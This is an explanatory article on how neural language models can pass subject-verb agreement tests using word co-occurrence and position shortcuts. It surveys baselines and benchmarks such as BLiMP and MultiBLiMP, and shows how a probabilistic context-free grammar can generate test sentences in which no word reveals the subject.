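# Word co-occurrence shortcuts in neural sentence models, and how grammar-generated test sets detect them

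## Subject-verb agreement as a test of syntax, and how a model can pass it without syntax

Subject-verb agreement is the rule that a verb matches its subject in number, as in *the kid plays* and *the kids play*. Researchers use it to test whether neural networks trained on text learn sentence structure or rely on simpler cues, such as which words are likely to be subjects. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary text because such cues usually lead to the right verb. One way to separate them is to write a small artificial grammar and use it to generate test sentences in which every noun is equally likely to be the subject. Lepori, Linzen and McCoy (2020) did this in *Representations of Syntax [MASK] Useful*. One of their networks did well on sentences from Wikipedia but performed at chance on 400 generated sentences.

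A neural network consists of many simple units, each of which computes a weighted average of its inputs and applies a simple function to the result. The weights start out random. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with the expected output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference. To process language, the network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers also learned in training. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, point out that words from similar contexts can get similar vectors, so that *table* is close to *desk* and far from *dog*. This already gives a network an easy way to treat nouns for living things as a group.

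A neural sentence model combines the vectors of all the words in a sentence. A recurrent network processes the words from left to right and updates a single vector that represents everything so far. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and what it overwrites. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, has direct access to all the earlier words. None of these standard designs has subjects or phrases built in, so any information a network has about them is learned from text.

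### What the rule demands

In *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the verb is plural because *keys* is plural. *Keys* is the head of the subject, the noun that the rest of the phrase modifies. *Cabinet* is closer to the verb but doesn't affect its form. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, chose agreement as a test because identifying the noun that the verb agrees with requires the structure of the sentence, not just word order. Any number of words can also separate the subject from the verb. In one of their examples, the ten words "on the far right that's quite old and run down" come between *building* and *is*. A model that looks back over a fixed number of words will eventually miss the subject.

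An attractor, like *cabinet* above, is a noun that comes between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number to the subject. People also make agreement errors after attractors, saying or writing *the keys to the cabinet is*. So an error after an attractor does not by itself prove that a speaker or a network lacks the agreement rule.

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models and found that agreement is now among the most heavily studied phenomena. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), for example, uses sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet", to study the internal workings of Pythia, a family of language models.

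### Two forms of the number prediction task

In the number prediction task, a model must predict whether a hidden or upcoming verb is singular or plural. The task has two main forms, which allow the model different shortcuts.

In the language-model form, the model reads only the words before the verb. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, so the tester looks up two of those probabilities and compares them. After *The keys to the cabinet*, the model is right if

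P(*are* | *The keys to the cabinet*) > P(*is* | *The keys to the cabinet*).

Both probabilities may be tiny. In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) scored networks this way after training them only to predict the next word. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses a variant that sums the probability over about 1,100 singular and plural verb pairs, so that the result does not depend on one verb.

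In the masked-verb form, a classifier network receives the whole sentence with the verb blanked out, as in *The girl MASK the ball*, and outputs a label, SINGULAR or PLURAL. Lepori and colleagues used this form because some of their networks combined words along a parse tree, and such networks cannot process a sentence from left to right.

Some tests take a mixed form. Linzen and colleagues trained a classifier that read only the words before the verb. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (2019) masks the verb for BERT, a transformer that predicts missing words from the words on both sides, and compares BERT's scores for two verb forms, such as *have* and *has*.

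Comparing two verb forms in the same context makes use of a minimal pair: two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, one grammatical and one not. It may seem simpler to check whether a model gives grammatical sentences a high probability and ungrammatical ones a low one. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why that fails. They write the probability of a sentence s as a sum over the messages m that someone might want to express, and over g, which is 1 if the speaker puts the message into words grammatically and 0 if the speaker slips:

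P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

A sentence can be improbable because it contains an error or because few people want to say what it means. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gives the grammatical *The moons emerge* a lower probability than the ungrammatical *The moon emerge*, because people mostly write about one moon. Critics of minimal pairs object that humans can judge a sentence without comparing it to another, and that if probability tracked grammar, some threshold would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues' account gives no reason to expect such a threshold, because the probability that someone wants to convey a given message, P(m), varies so widely. Consistent with this, they found across 280,000 English and Chinese pairs that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are not compared in pairs.

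The reply seems right, but it is a weaker defense than one might hope, because a minimal pair controls only the difference between its two sentences, and a shortcut relies on the other words, which both sentences share.

### Five shortcuts

Lexical shortcuts get the answer from which words occur. Position shortcuts get it from where the nouns stand. Neither kind needs a subject.

Nouns for living things are subjects more often than nouns for inanimate things, so a model can use animacy to guess the subject. In *The players MASK the ball*, an example from Lepori and colleagues, a model can pick *players* as the more likely subject and answer PLURAL because that noun is plural. It would give the same answer if the words were shuffled.

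Gulordava and colleagues give the example *dogs in the neighbourhood often bark*. Dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not, so a model that has often seen *dogs* with *bark* can choose the right verb form without working out which noun is the head. In the language-model version of the test, the model doesn't read the verb as part of the sentence, but the choice between *bark* and *barks* still reveals that the sentence is about barking.

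Word meanings alone are often enough to identify the subject of a transitive clause. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) took subjects, verbs and objects from real sentences, stripped the endings, shuffled the order and asked people which noun was the doer. English speakers got about 89% right and Russian speakers about 87%, where guessing gives 50%. A neural classifier on a similar task reached a median of 87% over 30 languages. This is not an agreement test, and the materials left out pronouns. But the subject noun usually shows whether the verb should be singular or plural, so the figures give a fair idea of how much a model could do with words alone.

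Those participants saw the verb, so they could use noun-verb pairing as well as animacy. The two cues conflict in one of the paper's examples, put here into the present tense with a plural subject: *The maps baffle the traveler*. Travelers are alive and maps are not, so animacy favours *traveler* as the subject and a singular verb. Knowledge of what baffles whom corrects that mistake. Masking the verb removes this correction, because noun-verb pairing is no longer available as a direct cue, but leaves the animacy cue just as strong.

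The classifier also has cues that the language-model form lacks, because it sees the words after the verb. Lepori and colleagues suspect that a network might learn a chance correlation between the grammatical number of subjects and that of their objects, though they did not measure it. Other cues are possible too. In *The players MASK their boots*, *their* strongly suggests a plural subject. An object can also restore some of the pairing cue, since a ball suggests kicking and kicking suggests players.

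A model can copy the number of the last noun before the verb. This works for *The boys kick the ball* and fails for *The boys by the red truck kick the ball*.

A model can instead remember the first noun of the sentence and ignore the rest. This gives it the right verb after both "the boys by the truck" and "the keys to the cabinet". In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) found that the noun governing the verb is also the first noun in around 80% of test sentences with several attractors. Their LSTM language model made more errors in a control test that broke this link, which shows that part of its success on apparently hard sentences had come from using the first noun.

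A model can ignore the sentence and always choose the verb form that is more common in its training text, such as *is* over *are*. A classifier can similarly answer SINGULAR every time, which would be right for 68% of the subjects in the corpus that Linzen and colleagues built. Lepori and colleagues ruled out this shortcut by using equal numbers of singular and plural sentences.

Real language models use some of these shortcuts temporarily as they learn. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested small Pythia models many times during training, with each size trained from ten different random starting points. At first the models nearly always gave *is* a higher probability than *are*. With other verbs they gave the plural form a higher probability, since *admire* is more common in the corpus than *admires*. Then, at around steps 128 to 512 for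 *is* and *are*, they began to match the verb to the noun next to it. Accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects followed by a plural noun and dropped on singular subjects followed by a plural noun. The models improved on every type of sentence only later. Most of these changes were not visible in the average score, which improved little until between steps 256 and 512. The study is exploratory, and the later improvement could reflect either the agreement rule or sensitivity to longer strings of words.

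### Why the difference matters

Take *The children play outside*. The rule gives *play*. So does every one of the five shortcuts: children are alive, children play, *children* is both the nearest noun and the first, and *play* is commoner than *plays*. No score on sentences like this one can show which method a model uses. Each shortcut needs a sentence on which it goes wrong:

| Shortcut | Sentence with the correct verb | Verb the shortcut picks |
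|---|---|---|
| Animacy cue | The rocks behind the goat **block** the path | blocks |
| Noun-verb pairing | The neighbours of the baker **bake** bread | bakes |
| Nearest noun | The keys to the cabinet **are** on the table | is |
| First noun | The toys that the boy **likes** | like |
| More frequent form | The keys **are** on the table | is |

Sentences that expose the nearest-noun shortcut are rare in natural text. In the Wikipedia test set of about 1.2 million sentences that Kuncoro and colleagues used, 94.7% have no attractor, 4.3% have one and 0.05% have four. A model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would therefore score about 95% overall and zero on the sentences with attractors. Testing only on sentences with several attractors defeats that shortcut, but a model that matches the verb to the first noun still gets 80% of them right.

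The same doubt applies to scores on existing sets of minimal pairs. On BLiMP, a widely used English set, Graichen and colleagues report median accuracies above 85% for every category of agreement. But Michaelov and Arnett note that a model that sees only five words at a time also does well above chance on a number of BLiMP's subtests. They suggest that if word-string statistics produce grammatical text most of the time, one might treat them as the explanation of the models' grammar rather than a confound. That is reasonable for explaining why a model's output is usually grammatical, but it doesn't help predict what the model will do with a sentence unlike those in its training text, where the rule still holds and the shortcut may not.

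### Senseless sentences

The idea of testing grammar on sentences that make no sense goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1957 compared *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* with the same words in reverse, *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless*. Both are nonsense, and very likely nobody had ever said either, but any English speaker recognises that only the first is grammatical. Chomsky concluded that being grammatical is different from being meaningful or statistically likely, because a statistical model would have to reject two previously unheard sentences on the same grounds.

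The claim about statistics has held up less well. In 2000 Fernando Pereira fitted a simple statistical model to newspaper text, and under that model the grammatical order was about 200,000 times more probable than the reverse. Testers adopted the separation of grammar from meaning. Gulordava and colleagues cite it as the inspiration for their own meaningless test sentences, which they illustrate with *The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep furiously*.

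Neither *ideas* nor *chair* normally occurs with *sleep*, so word co-occurrence doesn't help a model choose the verb here. Animacy doesn't help either, since both nouns are inanimate, and agreeing with the nearest noun, *chair*, gives the wrong verb. But *ideas* is still the first noun of the sentence, so a model that has learned only to match the verb to the first noun would choose *sleep* and be marked correct.

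## Finding out how much of a natural test set word and position cues can solve

Scores on an agreement test are better compared with those of a model that learned from the same kind of text without the structural information under test, either because the researchers deleted that information from its input or because the model is too simple to use it. The usual baseline is guessing, which gives 50% when there are two possible answers, but a network trained on a hundred thousand sentences isn't guessing, even if it has learned no syntax. Only the sentences that the simpler or deprived model gets wrong are much use as evidence that a network has learned syntax.

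### Networks that see only the nouns

Linzen and colleagues included such a baseline in their 2016 experiment. They collected about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia, cut each one off just before a present-tense verb and noted whether that verb was singular or plural. They didn't have to find the subject, since the verb's form shows its number. They trained on only about 121,500 sentences and kept 1.21 million for testing, because the hard constructions are rare and a small test set would have contained too few of them.

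Their LSTM was tiny, with 50 units, and it still predicted the wrong number only 0.83% of the time. They then trained LSTMs that saw only the nouns of each sentence, in their original order, so that *The keys to the cabinet* became *keys cabinet*. One of these networks saw common nouns only, and the other saw names and pronouns as well. Neither saw the preposition that puts the cabinet inside a phrase about the keys. Here is how often each went wrong, with two fixed rules for comparison:

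| What makes the prediction | Errors, all sentences | Errors when the last noun between subject and verb is an attractor |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, all words | 0.83% | 6.5% (singular subjects), 5.4% (plural subjects) |
| LSTM, common nouns only | 4.2% | 46.4% |
| LSTM, all nouns | 4.5% | 40% |
| Always SINGULAR | 32% | 0% or 100%, depending on the subject |
| Nearest noun | about 5% | 100% |

So networks that see only the nouns get about 95% of the agreement in Wikipedia right. The full network is only a little over three points more accurate, but it makes about 80% fewer errors. Errors are the better measure here because sentences that both kinds of network get right don't show any difference between them.

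The difference is much larger in the last column. Sentences with attractors are so rare that even a 46% error rate on them adds at most about two and a half points to the overall error rate.

Although 46.4% is close to chance, the noun-only networks weren't guessing at random. If they had always followed the nearest noun, they would have got every one of these sentences wrong, so they must have learned something that counteracts that cue, such as a preference for earlier nouns or for nouns that are often subjects. The experiment can't separate these two preferences, since the networks saw both which nouns occurred and in what order. A network that saw only whether each noun was singular or plural, in order, would isolate the effect of position, while one that saw the nouns in shuffled order would isolate the effect of the words.

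With four attractors in a row, the noun-only model's error rate rose to as much as 84%, far worse than chance. This is evidence that the model learned a wrong rule. It seems to choose the number that most of the nouns have, so it picks a singular verb when four singular nouns follow a plural subject. The full LSTM had an error rate of 17.6% on the same sentences, so the words between the nouns helped it a great deal.

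The full LSTM relied partly on a few short words. In sentences with one attractor, its error rate was 3.2% when the subject had no relative clause and 9.9% when it had one introduced by a word such as *that*. Without the introductory word, as in *The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill*, the error rate was 25%. Using *that* is a reasonable way to track structure, since it marks the start of a clause, but a network that tracked structure reliably would not depend on it so heavily.

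In one version of the task, Linzen and colleagues also gave the network the singular form of the coming verb, and it predicted whether the sentence needed the singular or the plural. In *People from the capital often eat pizza*, knowing that the verb is *eat* suggests that its subject is *people*, not *capital*. Errors fell only from 0.83% to 0.8%. This small drop is weak evidence that noun-verb pairing hardly matters, because the network was already right more than 99% of the time, mostly on sentences where several cues agree, so another cue could correct few errors. Measuring how much a model can solve with one cue requires giving it that cue and removing the others.

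The models being compared also need to have been trained on the same task. A language model that Linzen and colleagues trained only to predict the next word had an error rate of 6.78%, higher than that of the noun-only networks. But those networks were trained on the number prediction task, with the right answers supplied. The language model's higher error rate may reflect this difference in training as much as a failure to learn syntax.

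### A network that sees categories instead of words

The opposite experiment keeps the word order and grammatical categories but removes most of the words. Bernardy and Lappin (2017), in *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement*, did this with about 24 million examples of agreement from Wikipedia. They kept the 100 most common words and replaced every other word with a tag for its part of speech. The tags for nouns and verbs included number, so *The keys to the cabinet* became something like *the* PLURAL-NOUN *to the* SINGULAR-NOUN.

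They expected this to help, because the tags show the relevant feature directly and leave out distracting information about what keys and cabinets are like. But accuracy fell for both an LSTM and a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in successive layers. Increasing the vocabulary from 10,000 words to 100,000 generally improved the LSTM and gave mixed results for the convolutional network.

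Bernardy and Lappin offer two explanations for why networks do worse when tags replace words. Networks may learn syntactic patterns gradually from the vectors of individual words, so removing the words removes what they learn from. They may also use the meanings of words to decide which noun the verb goes with, which is the lexical shortcut. A tag for a plural noun does not distinguish "dogs" from "neighbourhoods", so a network that relied on animacy or noun-verb pairing would do worse with tags.

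Both explanations predict the drop in accuracy, so the drop doesn't show which is right. Words also carry grammatical information that the tags leave out. In *The report that the senators mentioned*, a reader who knows that *mentioned* needs an object can tell that *the report* is that object and that the relative clause may be complete, in which case the next verb belongs to *the report*. A past-tense verb tag doesn't show whether the verb needs an object. To tell the explanations apart, one could train a network on ordinary text with its full vocabulary, then test it on sentences whose words don't favour either noun.

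One of Bernardy and Lappin's results also suggests the opposite. They trained a language model with the same 100-word vocabulary and tested it by comparing the two forms of the particular verb in each sentence. It did much better than Linzen and colleagues' language model and also beat a far larger one from Google. They suspected that the small vocabulary had helped, but this is only a conjecture because they had not yet trained a language model with a larger vocabulary.

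### Turning an animacy cue into a score

These experiments measure what a mixture of cues can achieve. For a single cue in a simple sentence, arithmetic is enough. Take a sentence with one subject and one object and the verb blanked out, such as *The players MASK the ball*, and imagine a guesser that knows the number of each noun but ignores word order. If both nouns are plural, the answer is PLURAL whichever of them is the subject. The same goes for two singular nouns. The guesser needs to pick out the subject only when the numbers differ. If *a* is the share of those cases in which its cue picks the true subject, then

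accuracy = P(numbers same) + P(numbers differ) × *a*

Suppose that the numbers are the same half the time and that animacy picks the right noun in 80% of the other cases. Then

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

These illustrative values show how a mediocre cue can produce a high score. The guesser gets one in five of the informative sentences wrong and still scores 90%. Improving its cue from 80% to 90% accuracy would raise its score by only five points. With no cue (*a* = 0.5), it would score 75%, which is the proper chance level for such a guesser.

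Such a cue would probably do slightly better still on natural text. In Linzen and colleagues' corpus, 68% of subjects were singular. If the same were true of objects, independently of their subjects, subject and object would match in number about 56% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²), and a cue that picks the right noun 80% of the time would give the right number 91% of the time. Any tendency for plural subjects to go with plural objects would raise this further.

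Mahowald and colleagues' classifier reached 87% without word order. Using that figure for *a* gives a score of 93.5% if the subject and object match in number half the time. The 87% is probably too high for the masked-verb task, since their classifier saw the verb. It also covers all their clauses, while *a* should be measured only on clauses where the subject and object differ in number. Still, a network that scores in the low nineties on simple transitive sentences from a corpus has done no better than this guesser could.

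### Simple baselines on BLiMP

The same check applies to collections of minimal pairs. The standard crude model for these is the n-gram model, which estimates each word's probability from the few words before it. A 5-gram model uses only the previous four words and has no representation of phrases or subjects. Gulordava and colleagues also used n-gram models as baselines.

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) used templates to build *BLiMP*, which has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. They tested neural models on it, along with a 5-gram model they had trained on 3.1 billion words and punctuation marks of news text. The 5-gram model scored 61.2% overall and 60.3% on subject-verb agreement, compared with 81.5% and 89.0% for GPT-2 and 88.6% and 90.9% for individual people. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that local co-occurrence alone probably can't solve BLiMP.

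For BLiMP as a whole that seems fair. But the 5-gram model's 60.3% on agreement is an average of very uneven results. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) points out that four of the six agreement sets place the subject right next to the verb, as in *These casseroles disgust Kayla*. The 5-gram model did nearly as well as the neural models on those four, but scored far below chance on the other two, which have an attractor. High scores on the first four sets are therefore no evidence that a neural model knows more about agreement than which pairs of words occur together. The two sets with attractors are more informative, and GPT-2 scored 22 points lower with an attractor than without one.

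Another part of BLiMP shows even more clearly why averages mislead. In one set, the correct sentence is *Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad*, and the wrong one has *who* in place of *that*. In a companion set, the correct sentence is *Nina has learned who most men sound like*, and the wrong one has *that* in place of *who*. The 5-gram model got 83% on the first set and 18% on the second. It evidently favors *that* over *who*, a strong bias hidden by its average of about 50%. GPT-2 got 97% and 56%, which suggests that it has some of the same bias. Warstadt and colleagues use these sets to warn against taking success on one kind of pair as proof that a model has learned a general rule.

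### How far hand-written rules get

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues then tested BLiMP and a simpler set called Zorro, whose vocabulary suits models trained on speech to children. They compared BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on such speech, with 5-gram models trained on the same data, one using words and another using only part-of-speech tags. On Zorro, BabyBERTa averaged 78.9%, the word model 63.4% and the tag model 57.6%. But one of the two 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 sets of sentences and on about a third of BLiMP's sets.

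They also wrote a short rule by hand for each set, using only the positions and spellings of words. These rules scored 94.0% on Zorro and 84.4% on BLiMP. One of Zorro's sets contains sentences like *the lie on the foot is flat*, in which *lie* is a noun. The rule for this set checks whether the second word ends in *s* and whether the third item from the end, counting the full stop, is a plural form such as *are*. It accepts the sentence if both are true or neither is. It was right 98.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for BabyBERTa. The rule works because every sentence in the set has the same structure, with the subject and verb in the same positions.

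The rules did much worse on BLiMP's agreement sets, where their scores ranged from about 50% to 74%. One of them accepts a sentence if it contains an odd number of words ending in *s*. It correctly accepts *The sisters bake*, which has one such word, and rejects the ungrammatical *The sisters bakes*, which has two. But a second noun ending in *s* changes the count, and this rule got only about 55% on sentences with an attractor inside a relative clause. The 84.4% for BLiMP as a whole is therefore weak evidence of how well the rules handle agreement. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues make a better argument when they point out that the subject is the first noun in all six agreement sets, so a rule that compared the first noun with the verb could in principle solve them all.

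The success of a simple rule shows that the items are easy, but not that a larger model solves them in the same way. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues partly accept this. They don't claim that language models contain such rules, only that the possibility is hard to exclude.

The reply is stronger against the hand-written rules than against the 5-gram models. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote the rules knowing the answers, and chose a separate rule for each set. For the *who* and *that* pairs above, the rule for the first set is to choose the sentence without a question word, and the rule for the second is to choose the sentence with one. A model could follow both rules only if it could distinguish the two kinds of sentence, which requires much of the grammar that the test is about. The 5-gram models had no such help, because each was trained once on ordinary text and then used on every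 set.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also looked more directly for the influence of words. They used 519 sentence types from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook, each with eight sentences that share a structure but differ in their words. If only the structure mattered, all eight should get the same score. Within a type, human ratings varied by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, and the neural models' scores by 0.45 to 0.55. This difference is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models' scores came from sentence probabilities, which would vary among the eight sentences even if the models' grammar were perfect, for the reason Hu and colleagues give.

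### Do larger models fail where the simple ones do?

A more useful check is to divide a test set by whether a 5-gram model gets each pair right, then compare a large model's accuracy on the two parts. If the large model relied on the same local word statistics, it should do badly on the pairs the 5-gram model gets wrong.

*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in 33 languages. Its pairs test words like *anymore* rather than agreement. *Anymore* is fine in *She does not drink milk anymore* but not in *She drinks milk anymore*. Twelve multilingual language models averaged 94.5% on the pairs that the 5-gram model solved and 87.7% on the ones it didn't. A model that made the same choices as the 5-gram model would have scored zero on the second group, so these models clearly use information that the 5-gram model doesn't. The gap also shrinks as models get larger, from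 13.1 points for a version of Google's Gemma with one billion parameters (adjustable weights) to 2.8 for the version with 27 billion.

Still, whether the 5-gram model solved a pair predicted the large models' errors better than any other factor Güven and colleagues examined. Large models may rely partly on local word sequences, or some pairs may just be harder, for instance because the *not* is far from the *anymore*. The 5-gram model and every neural model did worse as that distance grew. Güven and colleagues recommend making n-gram scores standard for benchmarks of this kind, which seems right, especially as the scores take little compute.

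Warstadt and colleagues suggested answering the question another way, by testing whether a model extends agreement to invented words. A test in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses the made-up nouns *wug* and *wugs* as subjects, each followed by a prepositional phrase containing a noun of the opposite number. Because the subjects are invented, the model can't identify them from familiar noun-verb pairings, but it can still find them by choosing the first noun.

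### Balancing natural sentences

Some newer benchmarks are designed to have a smaller share of easy sentences. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) built *MultiBLiMP 1.0* by taking sentences from treebanks, which are collections of text with the grammatical relations marked, and changing the form of one word to make each sentence ungrammatical. From the resulting 1.4 million pairs, they selected 128,321 in 101 languages. All test agreement in number, person or gender.

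For each type of agreement in each language they kept at most 100 pairs, and they gave rare kinds of sentence a better chance of selection. For each candidate they looked at features such as the form of the subject, the form of the verb, the distance between them, and whether the nouns in between matched the subject or conflicted with it. They then weighted the candidate by

weight = 1 / (P(feature 1) × P(feature 2) × …)

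where each P is the share of candidates that have the same value for that feature. Suppose that 5% of the candidates have conflicting nouns and 95% do not. Other things being equal, a sentence with conflicting nouns then gets 19 times the weight of one without (0.95 / 0.05), and the two kinds start out with equal chances of filling a place. In practice the balance is only approximate, because the method treats the features as independent and because some languages have few sentences to choose from.

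This balancing addresses a problem in the work of Linzen and colleagues, where one sentence in twenty provided nearly all the evidence. Jumelet and colleagues found that conflicting nouns reduced the difference in probability that models assigned to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, while matching nouns increased it. Distance by itself did not reduce it. The best large models averaged 90.2% over all the languages and about 99% on English, so they make few errors on English agreement even after the balancing.

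The balancing does less to remove lexical shortcuts. It stops a few very common subjects from dominating the set, but people wrote the sentences to make sense, so animacy and noun-verb pairing still help a model choose correctly. Templates let the designer control these cues, but usually reduce variety. *RuBLiMP* (2024) compares its Russian benchmark, made from corpus sentences, with the Russian part of CLAMS, an agreement test made from templates. The Russian part of CLAMS has about 40,100 grammatical sentences but only 126 different words.

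## Writing a grammar in which no word gives the answer away

A program that picks words at random does not favor combinations that make sense, as a person would, but it needs a way to produce only grammatical sentences. Lepori and colleagues generated their 400 test sentences with a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), a set of rewrite rules that each have a probability.

### How a PCFG produces a sentence

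A context-free grammar has two kinds of symbols. Terminals are the words themselves. Nonterminals stand for types of words and phrases, such as Noun or PP (prepositional phrase), and each rule gives one sequence of symbols that can replace a nonterminal. In a PCFG every rule also has a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for the same nonterminal A add up to 1:

Σ P(A → β) = 1, where the sum runs over every sequence β that can replace A.

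O'Connor's (2021) lecture slides, *Constituent Syntax (II)*, reproduce a textbook example in which a sentence, S, becomes a noun phrase and a verb phrase with probability 0.80. With probability 0.15, an auxiliary verb comes before these two phrases, as in a question, and with probability 0.05, the sentence is a verb phrase alone, as in a command.

To generate a sentence, a program starts with S, picks one of the rules for S at random according to their probabilities, and replaces S with the right-hand side of that rule. It does the same with every nonterminal that appears until only words are left. The probability of a derivation is the product of the probabilities of the rules used. Some sentences have more than one derivation, and the probability of such a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of its derivations.

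"Context-free" means that the choice of a rule does not depend on where the symbol stands or what is around it. This limits how well a context-free grammar can describe real text. *Encoding Frequency Information in Lexicalized Grammars* gives the example of pronouns, which are more common as subjects than elsewhere. A grammar with one set of context-free probabilities for noun phrases can't reproduce this pattern or differences between verbs. In the newspaper text that the paper examines, pronouns and names make up about 38% of the subjects of verbs without an object, but 57% of the subjects of *believe*. For an agreement test, however, the writer wants rules to be chosen without regard to position or neighboring words.

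### The grammar behind the 400 sentences

In the grammar of Lepori and colleagues, most symbols come in a singular and a plural version, written here as *sg* and *pl*. DetP is a complete noun phrase with its determiner, and NP is the same phrase without the determiner. These are the rules for the singular versions and for the symbols without number:

| Symbol | Possible replacements | Probability |
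|---|---|---|
| S | DetP-sg VP-sg, or DetP-pl VP-pl | 1/2 each |
| DetP-sg | Det NP-sg | 1 |
| NP-sg | Adj NP-sg | 0.1 |
| NP-sg | NP-sg PP | 0.1 |
| NP-sg | Noun-sg | 0.8 |
| PP | Prep DetP-sg, or Prep DetP-pl | 1/2 each |
| VP-sg | Verb-sg DetP-sg, or Verb-sg DetP-pl | 1/2 each |
| Det | *the* | 1 |

The vocabulary is small:

- 17 nouns, each in the singular and the plural: *actor, bear, bird, car, chair, cloud, dancer, doctor, fern, nurse, plane, plant, president, singer, squirrel, student, teacher*
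- 17 verbs, each in both present-tense forms: *arrest, bite, bring, buy, carry, create, destroy, eat, fight, hate, kick, leave, like, love, please, shoot, take*
- 13 adjectives: *fancy, green, handsome, pretty, large, big, scary, nice, happy, sad, dangerous, evil, sloppy*
- 4 prepositions: *on, by, near, around*

Every sentence consists of a subject, a verb and an object, and both the subject and the object can include adjectives and prepositional phrases. All words of the same type are equally likely.

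The rule for S enforces agreement by assigning the same number to the subject and the verb. The labels *sg* and *pl* limit which word forms can appear. *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (2021) uses the same method to make verbs agree with their subjects in languages of invented words.

One of the sentences that the grammar can produce is *The fern near the sad teachers hates the singer*. Here is its derivation, leaving out the steps in which there is only one possible rule:

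| Choice | Probability | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| A singular subject and verb | 1/2 | the NP-sg VP-sg |
| Add a prepositional phrase to the subject | 0.1 | the NP-sg PP VP-sg |
| End the noun phrase with *fern* | 0.8 × 1/17 | the fern PP VP-sg |
| *Near*, followed by a plural phrase | 1/4 × 1/2 | the fern near the NP-pl VP-sg |
| Add the adjective *sad* | 0.1 × 1/13 | the fern near the sad NP-pl VP-sg |
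| End the noun phrase with *teachers* | 0.8 × 1/17 | the fern near the sad teachers VP-sg |
| *Hates*, followed by a singular phrase | 1/17 × 1/2 | the fern near the sad teachers hates the NP-sg |
| End the noun phrase with *singer* | 0.8 × 1/17 | the fern near the sad teachers hates the singer |

Multiplying these gives a probability of about one in 6.8 billion, so nobody is likely to sample this sentence twice. The grammar made the verb singular at the first step, before generating any noun. The test replaces the verb with MASK, and the right answer for *The fern near the sad teachers MASK the singer* is SINGULAR. The plural noun *teachers* is animate and next to the verb, so both animacy and the nearest-noun shortcut favor PLURAL.

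Most of the sentences are much simpler. Each noun phrase is a bare noun with probability 0.8, so about 64% of the set should look like *The bird kicks the chair*. Only 34 × 34 = 1,156 distinct inputs have this form, because the program's choice among 17 verbs is hidden from the network. In a sample of 400, about 256 sentences would have this form, and roughly 26 of those would repeat an earlier input, which makes the test slightly smaller than it looks. Adding nouns to the grammar would fix this, but adding verbs would not.

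### Why the nouns carry no information about their roles

The program picks subjects, objects and the nouns in prepositional phrases from the same list with the same probabilities. It also picks each one independently of all the other words. Ignoring number, this means that for a noun such as *teacher*

P(*teacher* | subject) = P(*teacher* | object) = P(*teacher* | in a prepositional phrase) = 1/17.

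The grammar produces *teacher* as subject with *ferns* as object exactly as often as the reverse. By Bayes' rule, knowing that a noun is *teacher* therefore doesn't change the probability that it is the subject. Someone who sees the two nouns of a simple sentence in scrambled order, *teacher* and *ferns*, has even odds of guessing which is the subject. Adjectives don't help either, since *sad* is as likely to modify *fern* as *teacher*.

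Animacy is a special case. Eleven of the 17 nouns are names for people or animals. The other six are *plane, plant, car, cloud, chair* and *fern*. (Plants are alive, but for this purpose they belong with the inanimate nouns, since they rarely do anything to anyone.) The probabilities for the subject and the object are:

| Subject | Object | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Animate | Inanimate | 11/17 × 6/17 = 22.8% |
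| Inanimate | Animate | 6/17 × 11/17 = 22.8% |
| Animate | Animate | 11/17 × 11/17 = 41.9% |
| Inanimate | Inanimate | 6/17 × 6/17 = 12.5% |

Animacy distinguishes the two nouns in only about 46% of sentences, and in those, guessing the subject by animacy is right half the time, which is no better than chance. So *a* is 0.5 in the formula for a guesser that ignores word order.

The result doesn't depend on having eleven animate nouns. With sixteen animate nouns and one inanimate noun, an animate subject with an inanimate object would still be exactly as likely as the reverse. But the subject and object would differ in animacy in only 11% of sentences, so the set would hardly test the cue. A nearly even split is therefore best.

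The subject and object nouns can depend on each other, as long as swapping them gives an equally likely sentence. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) used a PCFG to test whether networks can work out the meanings of new combinations of words, and it excluded sentences that repeat a noun, such as *The cat saw a cat*. This exclusion makes the subject and object slightly dependent on each other, but it treats them alike, so it would do no harm in an agreement test. Lepori and colleagues' grammar allows such repeats, and about one in 17 of its simple sentences should have the same noun twice, counting singular and plural forms as the same noun.

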